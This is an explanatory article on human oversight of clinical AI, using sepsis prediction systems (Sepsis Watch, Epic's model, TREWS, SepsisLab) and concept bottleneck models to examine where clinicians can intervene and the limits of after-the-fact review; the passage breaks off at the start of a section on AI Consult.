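# Human-in-the-loop design for clinical AI: intervention throughout decision-making and the limits of after-the-fact review

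## What "human in the loop" means in medicine, and where a person can intervene

Human-in-the-loop design means building an automated system so that a person can change its decisions while it is working. The word "loop" probably comes from control engineering, where a device such as a thermostat measures something, adjusts itself and measures again. In medicine the person is usually a clinician, and the system is software that reads a scan, estimates a patient's risk, proposes a diagnosis or drafts a letter.

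Clinicians usually intervene at the end of an AI-assisted decision. In the standard model of clinical decision support, as described in *Development and Translation of Human-AI Interaction Models into Working Prototypes* (Hussain, Iacovides and Lawton, 2024), the system makes a recommendation and the clinician decides. But people can also help decide what a system is for, which data it receives, when it raises an alarm and whether the hospital keeps using it. A point of intervention is any moment at which a person can change what a system does or what follows from it. Researchers and professional bodies disagree about how many of these points clinical AI needs. *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence* (Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis, 2026), a review of 134 studies, found that the field has no standard terminology, which makes the disagreement harder to follow.

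### Three modes of oversight

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) includes three of the most common terms for human oversight. An expert group wrote the guidelines as non-binding advice, though the EU's AI Act later made oversight of high-risk systems a legal duty. Human agency and oversight is the first of the guidelines' seven requirements for trustworthy AI, and the three terms describe ways to achieve it.

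*Human in the loop* means that a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system. A pharmacist who can alter each dose that a program proposes is in the loop. *Human on the loop* means that people can intervene during the system's design and monitor it in operation. A nurse who watches a self-adjusting insulin pump, and can stop it, is on the loop. *Human in command* means that people oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its effects on society, and decide whether, when and how to use it. A hospital committee that rules out the pump for small children is in command.

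Later writers have mostly kept only the monitoring half of what "on the loop" meant. Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2021), in *Let Me Take Over*, use the term in its now common sense, for a human supervisor who steps back while the system acts and interrupts only when needed.

The first definition is demanding because it covers "every decision cycle". A program that watches for deterioration may recalculate a patient's risk many times in a night, each time taking in data, analysing them and either raising an alert or not. A doctor who signs an order in the morning has intervened once, at the last step of one cycle. The expert group itself conceded that intervention in every cycle is often neither possible nor desirable. Everyday usage is looser. *Establishing and evaluating trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher and colleagues, 2024) defines the human in the loop as someone who can intervene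 in AI decisions and also in the steps of the underlying algorithm, yet its medical example is a physician who reviews a suggested diagnosis and then decides.

Methnani and colleagues point out that a person can be at the controls and still have too little information, or too few courses of action, to influence the system. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) require that an overseer understand when action is needed and have the power to take it. They warn that an arrangement without that power makes people responsible for harm they cannot prevent.

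### Four functions and one patient

Dividing a decision cycle into functions helps identify where a person might step in. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, so a system may gather data by itself and leave every choice to a person.

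Suppose a 70-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department feverish and confused. Her doctors suspect an infection and worry about sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to infection damages its own organs. The hospital runs a program that screens for early signs of sepsis.

The program first pulls the patient's temperature, pulse, blood pressure and laboratory results from the electronic record. At this stage, a nurse can retake a doubtful reading or send off a blood test that nobody has ordered yet. He can also add to the record that she takes a beta-blocker, a heart drug that can keep the pulse low even in a serious infection.

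Next the program turns the readings into a risk score. A doctor who knows about the beta-blocker can treat the score as too low. Before this patient arrived, the hospital could have changed the threshold for an alert or asked the developers to add heart drugs to the inputs.

The program then proposes an antibiotic and a litre of intravenous fluid. The doctor can pick another antibiotic because of an allergy, give less fluid because the patient's heart is weak, or wait for one more test. Rejecting or changing the AI's recommendation is called an override.

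Finally, someone carries out the plan, or the software automatically sends the order to the pharmacy and the infusion pump. A person can still hold the order or stop the pump partway through, but nobody can take back the antibiotic already in the patient's blood.

Approval usually comes after the program has chosen an action and before the action is carried out. By then the program has already interpreted the pulse without information about the beta-blocker, and a doctor reviewing the proposed prescription can't tell from it that the information was missing.

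Parasuraman and his co-authors used a ten-level scale for the automation of choosing and acting, from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human. Much of the argument about clinical AI concerns levels five to seven. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if a person approves. At level six, the person has a limited time to veto the suggestion before the computer carries it out. At level seven, the computer acts first and then informs the person.

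### The life of a system

People had shaped the sepsis program throughout its history, before this patient arrived. For this reason, Methnani and colleagues widen the loop to include the whole life of a system, from development to deployment and beyond. For a hospital, that includes design, purchase, deployment, monitoring and retirement.

During design, people decide which problem the system will address and which data it will learn from. Kowald and colleagues place understanding the problem and planning data collection at this stage, before anyone builds a model. At purchase, a hospital can ask whether the developers tested the product on patients like its own, and can decline to buy it. During deployment, staff decide who receives the alerts and what the recipients should do next. Monitoring means watching for drift, a loss of accuracy that occurs when patients, equipment or medical practice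 come to differ from those in the training data. Retirement is the decision to switch the system off.

Some health systems, such as Duke Health (2026), a hospital network in North Carolina, run programs that make evaluating, overseeing and monitoring AI part of their ordinary operations. But *Toward a responsible future* (2024), a set of recommendations on AI in clinical decision support, describes a lack of established ways to evaluate these tools before and after deployment, including ways to report the harm they cause.

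A person can intervene in one patient's care or over the life of an AI system, and the two differ in what they can affect. Gaube and colleagues distinguish them with examples from radiology. A radiologist who corrects one patient's AI-written report exercises real-time oversight. A designer who tracks the model's accuracy over many scans and eventually retrains it exercises systemic oversight, which comes too late for the patients already scanned but protects later ones. Gaube and colleagues also describe compliance oversight, in which, for instance, a hospital officer uses reports from patients to insist on retraining.

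### Two levels of collaboration

Clinicians can work with AI at two levels. In designer-user collaboration, the people who build a system and the clinicians who will use it decide together what it does and how it fits into clinical work. In user-system collaboration, a clinician and a running system each contribute in turn to a decision about one patient.

*It depends* (2024), a design study of software for chest X-rays, is an example of collaboration between designers and users. The researchers held 19 design sessions with 13 radiologists from seven clinical sites in Denmark and Kenya, and tried out mock-ups and three versions of a prototype that could prioritise scans and support decisions. The radiologists commented while the builders could still change the system, whereas radiologists who are given a finished product can only use it, work around it or ignore it.

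Research on how clinicians work with AI systems in use has mostly taken a narrow view. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) criticises the habit, which its authors admit to sharing, of studying situations in which the user simply accepts or rejects an AI output, such as a yes-or-no diagnosis. The nurse who adds the beta-blocker to the record does neither, so an experiment that measures only acceptance and rejection would miss his contribution, even though it might matter more to the patient than anything the doctor did later.

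The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) offers a current version of these distinctions in its proposed 2026 policies, which divide "human in the loop" into four loops. In the design loop, developers study what users need and work with them through repeated rounds of design. In the clinical loop, clinicians judge whether, when and how an AI output should inform care. The governance loop covers acceptable uses, accountability and performance standards, and is close to what the European group meant by human in command. The learning loop covers monitoring after deployment, which AMIA's diagram extends to users' behaviour and whether the system still merits trust. In the diagram, AMIA also warns that a human "check" is not enough.

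### Review after the output, and automation bias

The check AMIA has in mind takes two forms. In pre-release review, a clinician checks a finished AI output before it affects a patient, as when a doctor reads and signs a drafted prescription. In retrospective review, a clinician checks the decision after it has taken effect, perhaps by auditing a sample of last week's prescriptions. Both are after-the-fact review because the clinician starts checking only after the AI has finished.

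The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, supports review before a system's output is released. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) accepts that oversight can also take place during design and in later audits, but treats supervision of the running system as potentially the most consequential kind, because a person can still examine the system's behaviour and step in before its output takes effect. For the woman with the fever, this is the last chance to catch a wrong antibiotic before it can harm her.

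The value of human review depends on how the reviewer carries it out. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion without enough independent checking, can lead a clinician to accept a wrong recommendation or miss a problem the system did not flag. Experiments have found it even among experienced radiologists. Laziness can contribute, but a clinician may also doubt her own competence beside a system that handles complicated data, or fear the consequences of overriding a recommendation that later proves correct. The EDPS argues that if she accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated, even if a person signed it.

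### The argument for intervention throughout, and its rivals

The case for letting people intervene throughout, and not only at the end, rests on three premises:

1. Errors can enter at every stage, from the choice of training data to the delivery of a drug.
2. Some of those errors cannot be seen in the finished output.
3. Some actions cannot be undone.

Therefore a check at the end is not enough.

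Hidden errors are mainly a problem for pre-release review. A reviewer can check a draft letter against the record, but this won't reveal what the record itself is missing. Missing alerts are even harder to review. If the sepsis score stays below its threshold, a doctor who gets involved only after an alert has nothing to check. Irreversible actions are a problem for retrospective review, since an audit may find the wrong dose a week after the patient received it.

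If a final check is not enough, something more is needed, but the premises do not establish what. It could be more points where clinicians can intervene, better data, a more accurate model, or a decision not to use AI for the task. The premises also do not show that a person placed at an earlier stage would notice the error there.

One rival view is that adding checkpoints may leave a hospital with several weak checks instead of one good one. Methnani and colleagues argue for more meaningful control but acknowledge that human input at every step can be inefficient and create bottlenecks. Lazaros and colleagues add that badly designed automation can overwhelm people with alerts or make them complacent. For example, a nurse who confirms forty inputs an hour may start confirming them without reading them.

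Another rival view holds that an accurate system may do better if people leave it alone. The reasoning is arithmetical. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations and 20 are wrong. A reviewer catches half of the errors and puts them right, which saves 10 patients from a mistake. The same reviewer wrongly overrides 2 per cent of the 980 correct recommendations, which introduces about 20 new mistakes, so review has made the total worse. With 100 wrong recommendations instead of 20, the same reviewer would correct 50 and spoil 18, and review would clearly help. In general, if *e* is the AI's error rate, *c* the share of errors that the reviewer corrects and *f* the share of correct outputs that she spoils, review reduces the number of errors only when

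*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*).

As the AI improves, *e* shrinks and the condition becomes harder to meet. Gaube and colleagues allow for this by noting that human oversight can itself introduce inaccuracies and biases. Their most demanding standard for oversight requires people to intervene on wrong outputs, leave sound ones unchanged, and together with the AI outperform either working alone.

Defenders of review can reply that the calculation treats all mistakes as equal. If the reviewer's 10 corrections prevent deaths and her 20 wrong overrides cause only unnecessary blood tests, review is worth having. The calculation also assumes the error rate is known, but drift can raise it without anyone noticing.

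Methnani and colleagues propose one intermediate position, variable autonomy, in which control passes between person and machine as circumstances change. A hospital could, for example, let the system handle routine cases and call a clinician for unusual ones, but someone or something has to recognise the unusual cases. The EDPS identifies as flawed the assumption that automated systems will hand over atypical cases, because such systems are often poor at detecting their own limits and may have no way to pass a case to a person.

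### What researchers have studied so far

These disputes are partly factual, and researchers have gathered considerable but uneven evidence. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 empirical studies published between January 2015 and October 2025, selected from 17,463 records. Of these, 88 concerned diagnosis, 26 treatment decisions, 20 screening and triage, and 11 administrative work and documentation, with some studies counted in more than one category.

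Of the 140 studies, 121 (about 86 per cent) reported positive results. Strong and colleagues caution that this figure does not estimate how often collaboration between people and AI helps patients. A "positive" result might be a more accurate diagnosis, a faster reading or a doctor saying she would like to use the tool, and many studies were done in controlled settings. Of the 26 studies on treatment, four measured what happened to patients. Only 86 of the 140 compared people working alone with people working with AI, and even that comparison does not show whether the same clinicians would have done better by intervening earlier.

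Research has examined the burdens of review less than the benefits of AI. Strong and colleagues describe "hidden work" that measures of speed can miss: clinicians verify outputs, settle disagreements with the system, deal with false alarms and explain its behaviour to colleagues and patients. Of the 140 studies, 57 explicitly measured trust, but only six of those tested whether it matched how often the system was right. Eleven were designed to study how a hospital puts such a system into use. Deskilling, the loss of a clinician's unaided ability after regular work with an automated aid, came up only occasionally, and no study tracked it systematically over time.

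## Sepsis Watch at Duke: clinicians as partners in design and deployment

Sepsis Watch is a program that Duke Health built to find emergency patients who may be developing sepsis and track their treatment. Duke University Hospital switched it on in its emergency department on 5 November 2018, after more than two years of work in which doctors and nurses helped make most of the decisions. Its builders describe the project in *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) and *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020). Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who co-wrote both papers, studied the project with separate funding.

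Before Sepsis Watch, Duke used an alert for deteriorating patients that popped up in the electronic record, more than 100 times a day for some high-risk patients. Staff could intervene each time, but they cancelled 86 per cent of the notifications, and patient outcomes did not improve. Although many of those cancellations were probably correct, they did not make later alerts less likely or send them to somebody with time to read them.

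### Choosing the problem and defining sepsis

Frontline clinicians proposed the project in October 2015 because they believed that most failures in sepsis care happened after somebody had recognised the disease. US hospitals must report how often they complete a set of treatment steps called SEP-1, which includes antibiotics and blood cultures within three hours, and Duke's record was poor. Sendak and colleagues report on 1,377 patients who developed sepsis in the emergency department between March and August 2018. Within three hours, 90 per cent had blood cultures and 62 per cent had antibiotics, but only 51 per cent had both of these and a lactate test, a blood test that helps show how severe the illness is.

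The team therefore designed much of the software to track treatment through to the end, to guard against forgotten steps. Reviewing the alert can't catch them, because a doctor can correctly diagnose sepsis and the patient can still miss a treatment step due six hours later, perhaps on another doctor's shift.

The clinicians also had to define sepsis for the program. Medicine has no single accepted definition, and experts reviewing the same cases often disagree. A group of clinicians from several specialties chose the measurements, cut-offs and time windows, and kept them close to SEP-1. Their definition determined which past patients counted as sepsis cases in the model's training data. If a definition leaves out some kind of patient, the model will tend to give similar patients low scores, and no reviewer will see an alert for them.

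Duke's clinicians chose their target carefully and locally, but by following SEP-1 they may still have chosen a weak proxy for what patients need. A systematic review described in CIDRAP's *Study casts more doubt on benefits of CMS sepsis bundle* found no evidence that hospitals' compliance with SEP-1 was associated with lower mortality.

Clinicians specified and checked every type of data that the model used. For three months before launch, the program ran on live data in a "silent period" while the team corrected mismatches caused by changes in data formats. A laboratory result that arrives in the wrong field can distort the scores of many patients. The model gives no reasons for its scores, so a doctor who is told about one of these patients learns only that the risk is high. Duke's clinical leaders had accepted the lack of explanations in exchange for better performance, partly because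 the treatment steps are much the same whatever has caused the sepsis.

### The alert threshold and the person who receives the alert

The model calculates each patient's risk every hour. The application shows patients whose risk exceeds 60 per cent on red cards and those who already meet the criteria for sepsis on black cards. At the 60 per cent threshold, the model's positive predictive value was 20 per cent, so about four in five alerts were false alarms.

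The team set the high-risk threshold with the workload in mind, agreeing that one nurse could handle up to four high-risk alerts an hour. Clinical leaders then reviewed 50 high-risk cases from the silent period, each after a 72-hour delay, to check that the threshold made sense. The department had roughly 200 visits a day. On an average day, about 7 patients were at high risk and about 14 met the criteria for sepsis.

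The threshold protects staff from the overload that ruined the earlier pop-ups. A doctor can reject one false alarm in seconds, but judging alerts one at a time doesn't control how many arrive. The check on 50 cases included only high-risk ones, so it could show how many alerts were false but not how many septic patients had stayed below the threshold. For that, the team had to rely on tests against past records.

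The clinicians also decided to send the alerts to the rapid response nurses, a specialised team that goes to deteriorating patients all over the hospital, rather than to the emergency physicians, who had the least attention to spare. A nurse watches the application on a tablet and telephones the emergency physician responsible for each flagged patient. The physician decides whether to treat. If the patient is to be treated, the nurse moves them to a treatment list and follows the remaining steps. Nurses may not diagnose or treat sepsis on their own authority.

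The first version of the application had a "snooze" state that hid a patient for 12 hours. If the patient got worse during that time, the nurse would have no card to question. The second version, which Duke introduced in January 2019, removed the snooze state and kept all patients visible.

Duke did not test these choices separately, so nobody knows how many errors each prevented. The case for them rests mostly on reasoning about how they would prevent errors, and on the failure of the earlier system.

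### The nurses' work

The telephone call was much harder than the design suggested. Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins studied it in *Repairing Innovation* (2020), a report for Data & Society, a research institute that examines the social effects of technology. They argue that a new system breaks existing working relationships, and that somebody has to repair them before the system can work. At Duke, the rapid response nurses did most of this "repair work".

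Before Sepsis Watch, the nurses had rarely dealt with emergency physicians. Now a nurse who had not seen the patient was calling the doctor who had, to suggest that the patient might have sepsis. Royer (2020), in a summary of the report, describes early tension over this reversal of the usual hierarchy. Some emergency physicians did not consider sepsis a priority for their department and complained that the calls interfered with their professional judgement. Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair* recounts that nurses used their knowledge of the team's schedules and asked physicians how they were doing, to gauge their mood.

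Nurses also changed how the system worked. Under the original design, a nurse would see a card and call the doctor. But nurses began, on their own initiative, to open the patient's full record first so that they could present the whole case and answer the doctor's questions. Someone who knew critical care was therefore adding information to the score before it reached the doctor who would act on it. Sendak and colleagues observed that staff may have trusted the model too much early in the pilot and adjusted as they gained experience.

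The nurses' contribution makes the system hard to evaluate. Elish and Watkins wonder whether care improved because of the algorithm or because regular phone calls kept doctors thinking about sepsis. A fair test would have the same nurses do the same job with a much simpler score, but Duke did not run one.

Sendak and colleagues estimate that the arrangement took about 8,000 hours of staff time, roughly four years of full-time work for one person, not counting the students and clinical fellows who took part. A small hospital could hardly repeat that for each program it wants to use.

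The Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which led the project, reports that Duke has doubled its compliance with the three-hour part of SEP-1 since the launch. The starting point can't have been the 51 per cent given above, because doubling that would exceed 100. The institute's figure comes from Duke's quarterly reports to the federal government, for which hospitals check a random sample of charts. The registered trial also leaves the effect of Sepsis Watch uncertain. Veeva's *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch*, a copy of the trial's public record, lists all 32,003 patients in a single group with no randomisation. The builders had considered randomising but worried that a few intensively trained nurses would carry their new habits over to the comparison patients, so they compared the periods before and after launch instead. A hospital working to raise a score that the government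 was about to publish might have improved without the tool.

Before-and-after results from elsewhere are encouraging but have the same weakness. The University of California San Diego sent alerts from its own sepsis model, COMPOSER, to emergency nurses. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* covers 6,217 septic patients there. In that study, according to Physician's Weekly, deaths in hospital fell by 1.9 percentage points and compliance with the treatment steps rose by 5 points.

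### The Epic model: buying the choices ready-made

When a hospital buys a sepsis model, the vendor has already made many of these decisions. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records to Duke and many other American hospitals, offered a sepsis model with its software. Epic had developed the model on about 405,000 encounters at three health systems, and hundreds of hospitals could turn it on without building anything.

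Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's health system. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model flagged 18 per cent of all hospitalisations but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, a sensitivity (the share of true cases caught) of 33 per cent. About one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. The area under the curve, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, was 0.63. Random guessing would score 0.5, and Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 in its own documents.

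A perfect reviewer at Michigan, who rejected every false alert and acted on every true one, would have eliminated some 6,100 false alarms, but the 1,709 missed patients would still have had no warning from the program. Their doctors could recognise sepsis without it, and often did. Lowering the threshold would have caught more of these patients but also produced even more alerts.

The contrast with Duke does not measure the effect of collaboration, because Wong and colleagues tested a score, while Duke reports on a score together with a team of nurses. The two groups also defined sepsis differently and studied different patients. Duke's best area under the curve, 0.94, comes from a test its own developers ran at their own hospital, the kind of figure that fell when outsiders tested Epic's model.

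Epic has since begun advising hospitals to train its sepsis model on their own patients before using it, Casey Ross reported for STAT in *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* (2022). The company also adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and made the model rely less on doctors' orders for antibiotics. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so a model that depends on those orders can look accurate while giving them no new information. Some of the same criticism applies to Sepsis Watch, whose inputs include antibiotics given and lactate tests taken.

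All of these repairs concern training data, definitions and inputs, which the clinicians who received the alerts could not change. Who should have found the faults sooner is still an open question. In *Beyond the algorithm*, Agyei (2026) includes the Epic model among four examples of an "accountability vacuum", in which institutions have not clearly decided who must validate, monitor and correct a clinical system.

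### TREWS: what happens when doctors respond

The best-known evidence on how clinicians respond to sepsis alerts comes from the Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System (TREWS) at Johns Hopkins. Scientific American reported that about 2,000 clinicians at five sites used it over two years, in more than 760,000 patient encounters. TREWS prompts a clinician to evaluate each alert in the electronic record and then confirm or dismiss the suspicion of sepsis.

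Henry, Adams and colleagues (2022), in *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system*, found that a physician or another senior clinician evaluated 89 per cent of alerts and confirmed 38 per cent of those. The system had identified 82 per cent of the sepsis cases. Clinicians who had dealt with its alerts before were more likely to respond, as were those in emergency departments. The contrast with Duke's old pop-ups suggests that a hospital can get clinicians to attend to alerts without having a nurse telephone them.

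*Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes* (Adams, Henry and colleagues, 2022) examined 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before anyone began antibiotics. After adjustment for differences between the patients, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among those whose alert nobody confirmed in that time, a relative reduction of about 19 per cent.

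This doesn't show that TREWS lowered mortality by that amount. Every patient in the study had TREWS, and the comparison was based on how quickly somebody confirmed the alert. A doctor may confirm quickly because the signs of sepsis are plain, or because the ward is quiet and well staffed, and either could improve a patient's chances with or without an alert. Statistical adjustment can account for differences in the record, such as age and blood pressure, but the record may contain little about a busy night or a confusing presentation. Suchi Saria, who led the research, had also founded Bayesian Health, the company that developed the system. The findings fit the view that an alert helps only if somebody acts on it, but it would take a randomised trial to measure how much it helps.

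### Whether the collaboration lasts

Clinicians at Duke kept some control over Sepsis Watch after launch. During the pilot, a committee of nursing, medical and administrative leaders met monthly, discussed individual cases and approved every change. Nurses could comment through a two-minute survey on the tablet. One early complaint was about the calls nurses made when a doctor had ordered treatment but nobody had given it. They had been ringing a charge nurse, who was supposed to pass the message on, and the committee let them ring the bedside nurse directly. The clinical team had also openly discussed switching the system off if care did not improve.

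Some problems appear only at this stage. If Sepsis Watch prompts early treatment and the patient never develops sepsis, the record will show a high-risk patient who stayed free of it. A model retrained on such records could learn to rate similar patients as low risk. Sendak and colleagues call this feedback loop an unsolved problem. Reviewing a single alert would not reveal it, and the distortion may grow as the program becomes more effective.

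Duke may be unusual in having kept clinicians involved. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments, in which nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing but none reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight after launch. Yesil does not name the review or explain how the studies were found and selected, so it is hard to tell how representative they are. The headline also overstates the finding, because a hospital may have had oversight that the study did not mention, particularly if the researchers stopped writing when the system went live.

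Still, other work suggests the same. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, a review of ways hospitals can check a system's accuracy in use, found 39 relevant sources. A third were opinion papers or narrative reviews, another third were simulations, and only one was a guideline. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes a working exception, an AI agent inside the electronic record whose developers combine live feedback from clinicians with technical monitoring and controlled experiments. The developers know of no earlier system that combined all three, which suggests that such arrangements are rare.

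Many co-design projects never reach launch. Seelam, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion*, worked with eight perfusionists, the specialists who run the heart-lung machine during surgery. Six gave interviews about their work, four commented on rough sketches of a screen, and five tried a more finished prototype, with some taking part more than once. The perfusionists wanted to keep control of decisions. They preferred a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no checks, to two other ways of explaining a recommendation. In the final test, they completed 84 per cent of their tasks.

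Experts on the research team, not an AI model, wrote the recommendations on the screen by hand from past operations. This let the researchers study the layout without worrying about a model's accuracy. The participants were volunteers recruited through professional networks and social media, and may have liked the idea of AI more than their colleagues do. A group this small can still point out that a screen hides a number they need, but it can't tell the designers how often a real model would be wrong in the middle of an operation, or whether a perfusionist with several monitors to watch would notice. Duke's clinicians learned that kind of thing in the silent period and the first months of use, when they had a working system to critique.

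## Intervening while the decision is being formed: SepsisLab and AI Consult

Clinicians at Duke shaped Sepsis Watch before and after its launch, but for each patient the program gave them a finished score. Other designers have tried to involve clinicians earlier, while they are still working out what is wrong with a patient. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023) built one such prototype, SepsisLab, after asking clinicians what they thought of the Epic sepsis model, and describe it in *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*.

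### Why clinicians ignored a risk score

The researchers interviewed five physicians and one intensive care nurse from the same American hospital, who had between 4 and 17 years of experience. All six had used the Epic model and had come to ignore it.

Their first complaint was that the score came too late. An emergency physician said that doctors who went strictly by the tool would usually be three to four hours behind. The model needs data, and newly arrived patients have few results on record. Sometimes the alert appeared after a doctor had already diagnosed sepsis and ordered antibiotics, but hospital policy still required someone to respond. The clinicians also found the score inaccurate and hard to interpret. Epic provided a breakdown of what had contributed to each score, but only one of the six clinicians knew it was there.

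Zhang and colleagues think a better algorithm or interface could fix these faults but not a deeper problem. They divide diagnosis into four steps: forming hypotheses, gathering data, testing the hypotheses and deciding. The Epic model contributes only to the last step, which doctors regard as their own job. One physician complained that it "tries to just make a decision" and that he is then expected to do everything that follows. The researchers conclude that clinicians saw the model as a competitor and wanted help with the earlier steps, such as knowing which test to order.

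Six interviews can't establish that this was the main reason. People tend to ignore a late and unreliable score whichever step it addresses. Clinicians at Johns Hopkins responded to most TREWS alerts, even though those alerts also concern the last step.

### Suggesting the next test

SepsisLab estimates a patient's risk of sepsis now and over the next four hours, and graphs the estimate with a band showing its uncertainty. Next to the graph, it lists the five missing laboratory tests that would narrow the band most. A clinician can select a test and see its expected effect before anyone draws blood.

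To measure uncertainty, the software fills in each missing result with many plausible values and runs the model on each set. The uncertainty, *U*, is the standard deviation of the predicted risks. A large *U* means the prediction depends heavily on the missing results. The software then assumes a particular result for one test, *i*, and recalculates the uncertainty. It repeats this for 500 possible results and takes the average, *U*ᵢ. The value of the test is the expected reduction in uncertainty, *U* − *U*ᵢ.

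Suppose *U* is 0.20 for a newly arrived patient, and that on average, knowing the lactate level would reduce it to 0.12 and knowing the white cell count would reduce it to 0.17. SepsisLab would list lactate first because that test would reduce *U* by 0.08, compared with 0.03 for the white cell count.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records. The model's area under the curve was 0.79 with every laboratory result hidden, 0.89 when the algorithm chose 9.6 per cent of the results to reveal, and 0.90 with all of them. Revealing that small selection gave almost all the improvement in accuracy, at least on old records where the results were already available.

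The researchers then showed the prototype to the same six clinicians, using the cases of ten past patients, half of whom had had sepsis. Each session lasted about half an hour. All six liked the suggested tests, and two said the new design made them feel less in competition with the AI. One physician warned against showing too much information at once.

The study did not measure whether anyone diagnosed sepsis sooner or more accurately. The prototype was not connected to the hospital's record system, and nobody used it with a sick patient waiting. Some enthusiasm was to be expected, because the researchers had asked the same six clinicians what they wanted and built the prototype to match.

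SepsisLab ranks tests by how much they reduce the model's uncertainty, which may not match how much they help the patient. A lactate result might narrow the estimated risk from 60–90 per cent to 75–80 per cent, even though the doctor would give antibiotics anywhere in the wider range. The software also suggests only laboratory tests, so it would not have prompted anyone to ask the feverish woman in the emergency department about her beta-blocker.

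Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in a larger experiment on cancer care, reported in *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*. The AI system sets out possible treatments together with the missing information that could change the choice between them. The researchers asked 250 physicians in China to each write plans for three cases unaided, three with a reference tool that searched the same knowledge base, and three with the AI system. Senior specialists had listed in advance what a good plan for each case should contain. On a scale of 0 to 100, the physicians averaged about 53 unaided, 61 with the reference tool and 66 with the AI.

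The system's own plans scored 19 points higher than those of the physicians using it. Physicians may have left out good suggestions, or the score may favour the systematic way software writes a plan. The score measures the content of a plan, not patient outcomes. Several of the researchers also work for Medlinker, whose staff helped develop the system.

### Correcting the steps inside a model

With SepsisLab, a clinician can supply a missing fact but can't change how the model uses it. A concept bottleneck model allows that kind of correction. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), by Koh and colleagues, describes a model with two stages. The first stage takes the input *x*, such as an X-ray, and predicts named findings, or concepts, *c*. The second stage predicts the outcome *y* from *c* alone. The concepts are called a bottleneck because the second stage never receives *x*.

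Take an X-ray of an arthritic knee. Suppose the first stage grades two findings from 0 to 3, bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and the second stage calculates severity as

*y* = 0.5 × spurs + 0.8 × narrowing.

The model detects no spurs (grade 0) and grades the narrowing 2, so *y* is 1.6. A radiologist notices a clear spur and changes the spur grade from 0 to 2. The second stage recalculates *y* as 1.0 + 1.6 = 2.6. If the clinic refers patients to a surgeon when *y* is above 2, this patient now gets a referral.

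If the model had reported only a score of 1.6, the radiologist could have rejected it but not found out that a missed spur had caused it. Because the screen also shows the concepts, she can correct that mistake and keep the rest of the model's work.

She can correct only the findings that the designers included. If the knee is swollen with fluid and the model has no concept for fluid, she has nowhere to enter it. Her corrections can also be wrong. If she mistakes a shadow for a spur, *y* rises to 2.6 just as it did before, because the model uses good and bad corrections in the same way. Experiments often leave this problem out because researchers usually simulate the clinician by replacing the model's predictions with the true values, which makes every correction right.

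A third problem is leakage, which occurs when the grade for one concept carries information about something else. The first stage usually produces fractions, not whole grades. During training, it may learn to give knees without spurs a spur grade of 0.2 if they have fluid and 0 if they don't, and the second stage may learn to use the difference. A radiologist who correctly changes the 0.2 to 0 then deletes the information about the fluid, which makes the final prediction worse.

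Koh and colleagues found that how well corrections work depends partly on how developers train the two stages. They can train the second stage on true findings or on the first stage's predictions, or train both stages together. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) proposes a training penalty that limits how much extra information the concepts can carry. In simulated corrections, models trained this way became steadily more accurate as the researchers fixed more groups of concepts. However, the leakage test used photographs of birds, and a bird's wing colour is easier to identify than a faint shadow on a scan.

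A busy clinician won't check every concept, so someone must also decide which to check first. Koh and colleagues suggested choosing the concept expected to be most informative, much as SepsisLab ranks its laboratory tests. *Concept Bottleneck Models* left open how well this would work, and *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) noted that such corrections still lacked a principled approach.

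Rhino-Cyt, a clinical program for examining cells from the lining of the nose, applies a related idea. It finds the cells in a microscope image, sorts them into nine types and counts them, and a specialist uses the counts to make a diagnosis. *A Human–AI interaction paradigm and its application to rhinocytology* (Desolda, Dimauro and colleagues, 2024) describes a redesign that lets physicians question and change the classification while working towards a diagnosis. They can also start a simple retraining of the model from new examples or their own feedback. Koh and colleagues had also asked how a model might learn from corrections and avoid repeating its mistakes, a question the retraining addresses. When specialists tried the new version, the designers learned that explanations should be available on demand, because not every user wants one at every step.

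### AI Consult: software that checks the clinician

AI Consult reverses these roles, so the clinician does the work and the software checks it for mistakes. Penda Health, a company that runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, built the tool on OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a year's internship.

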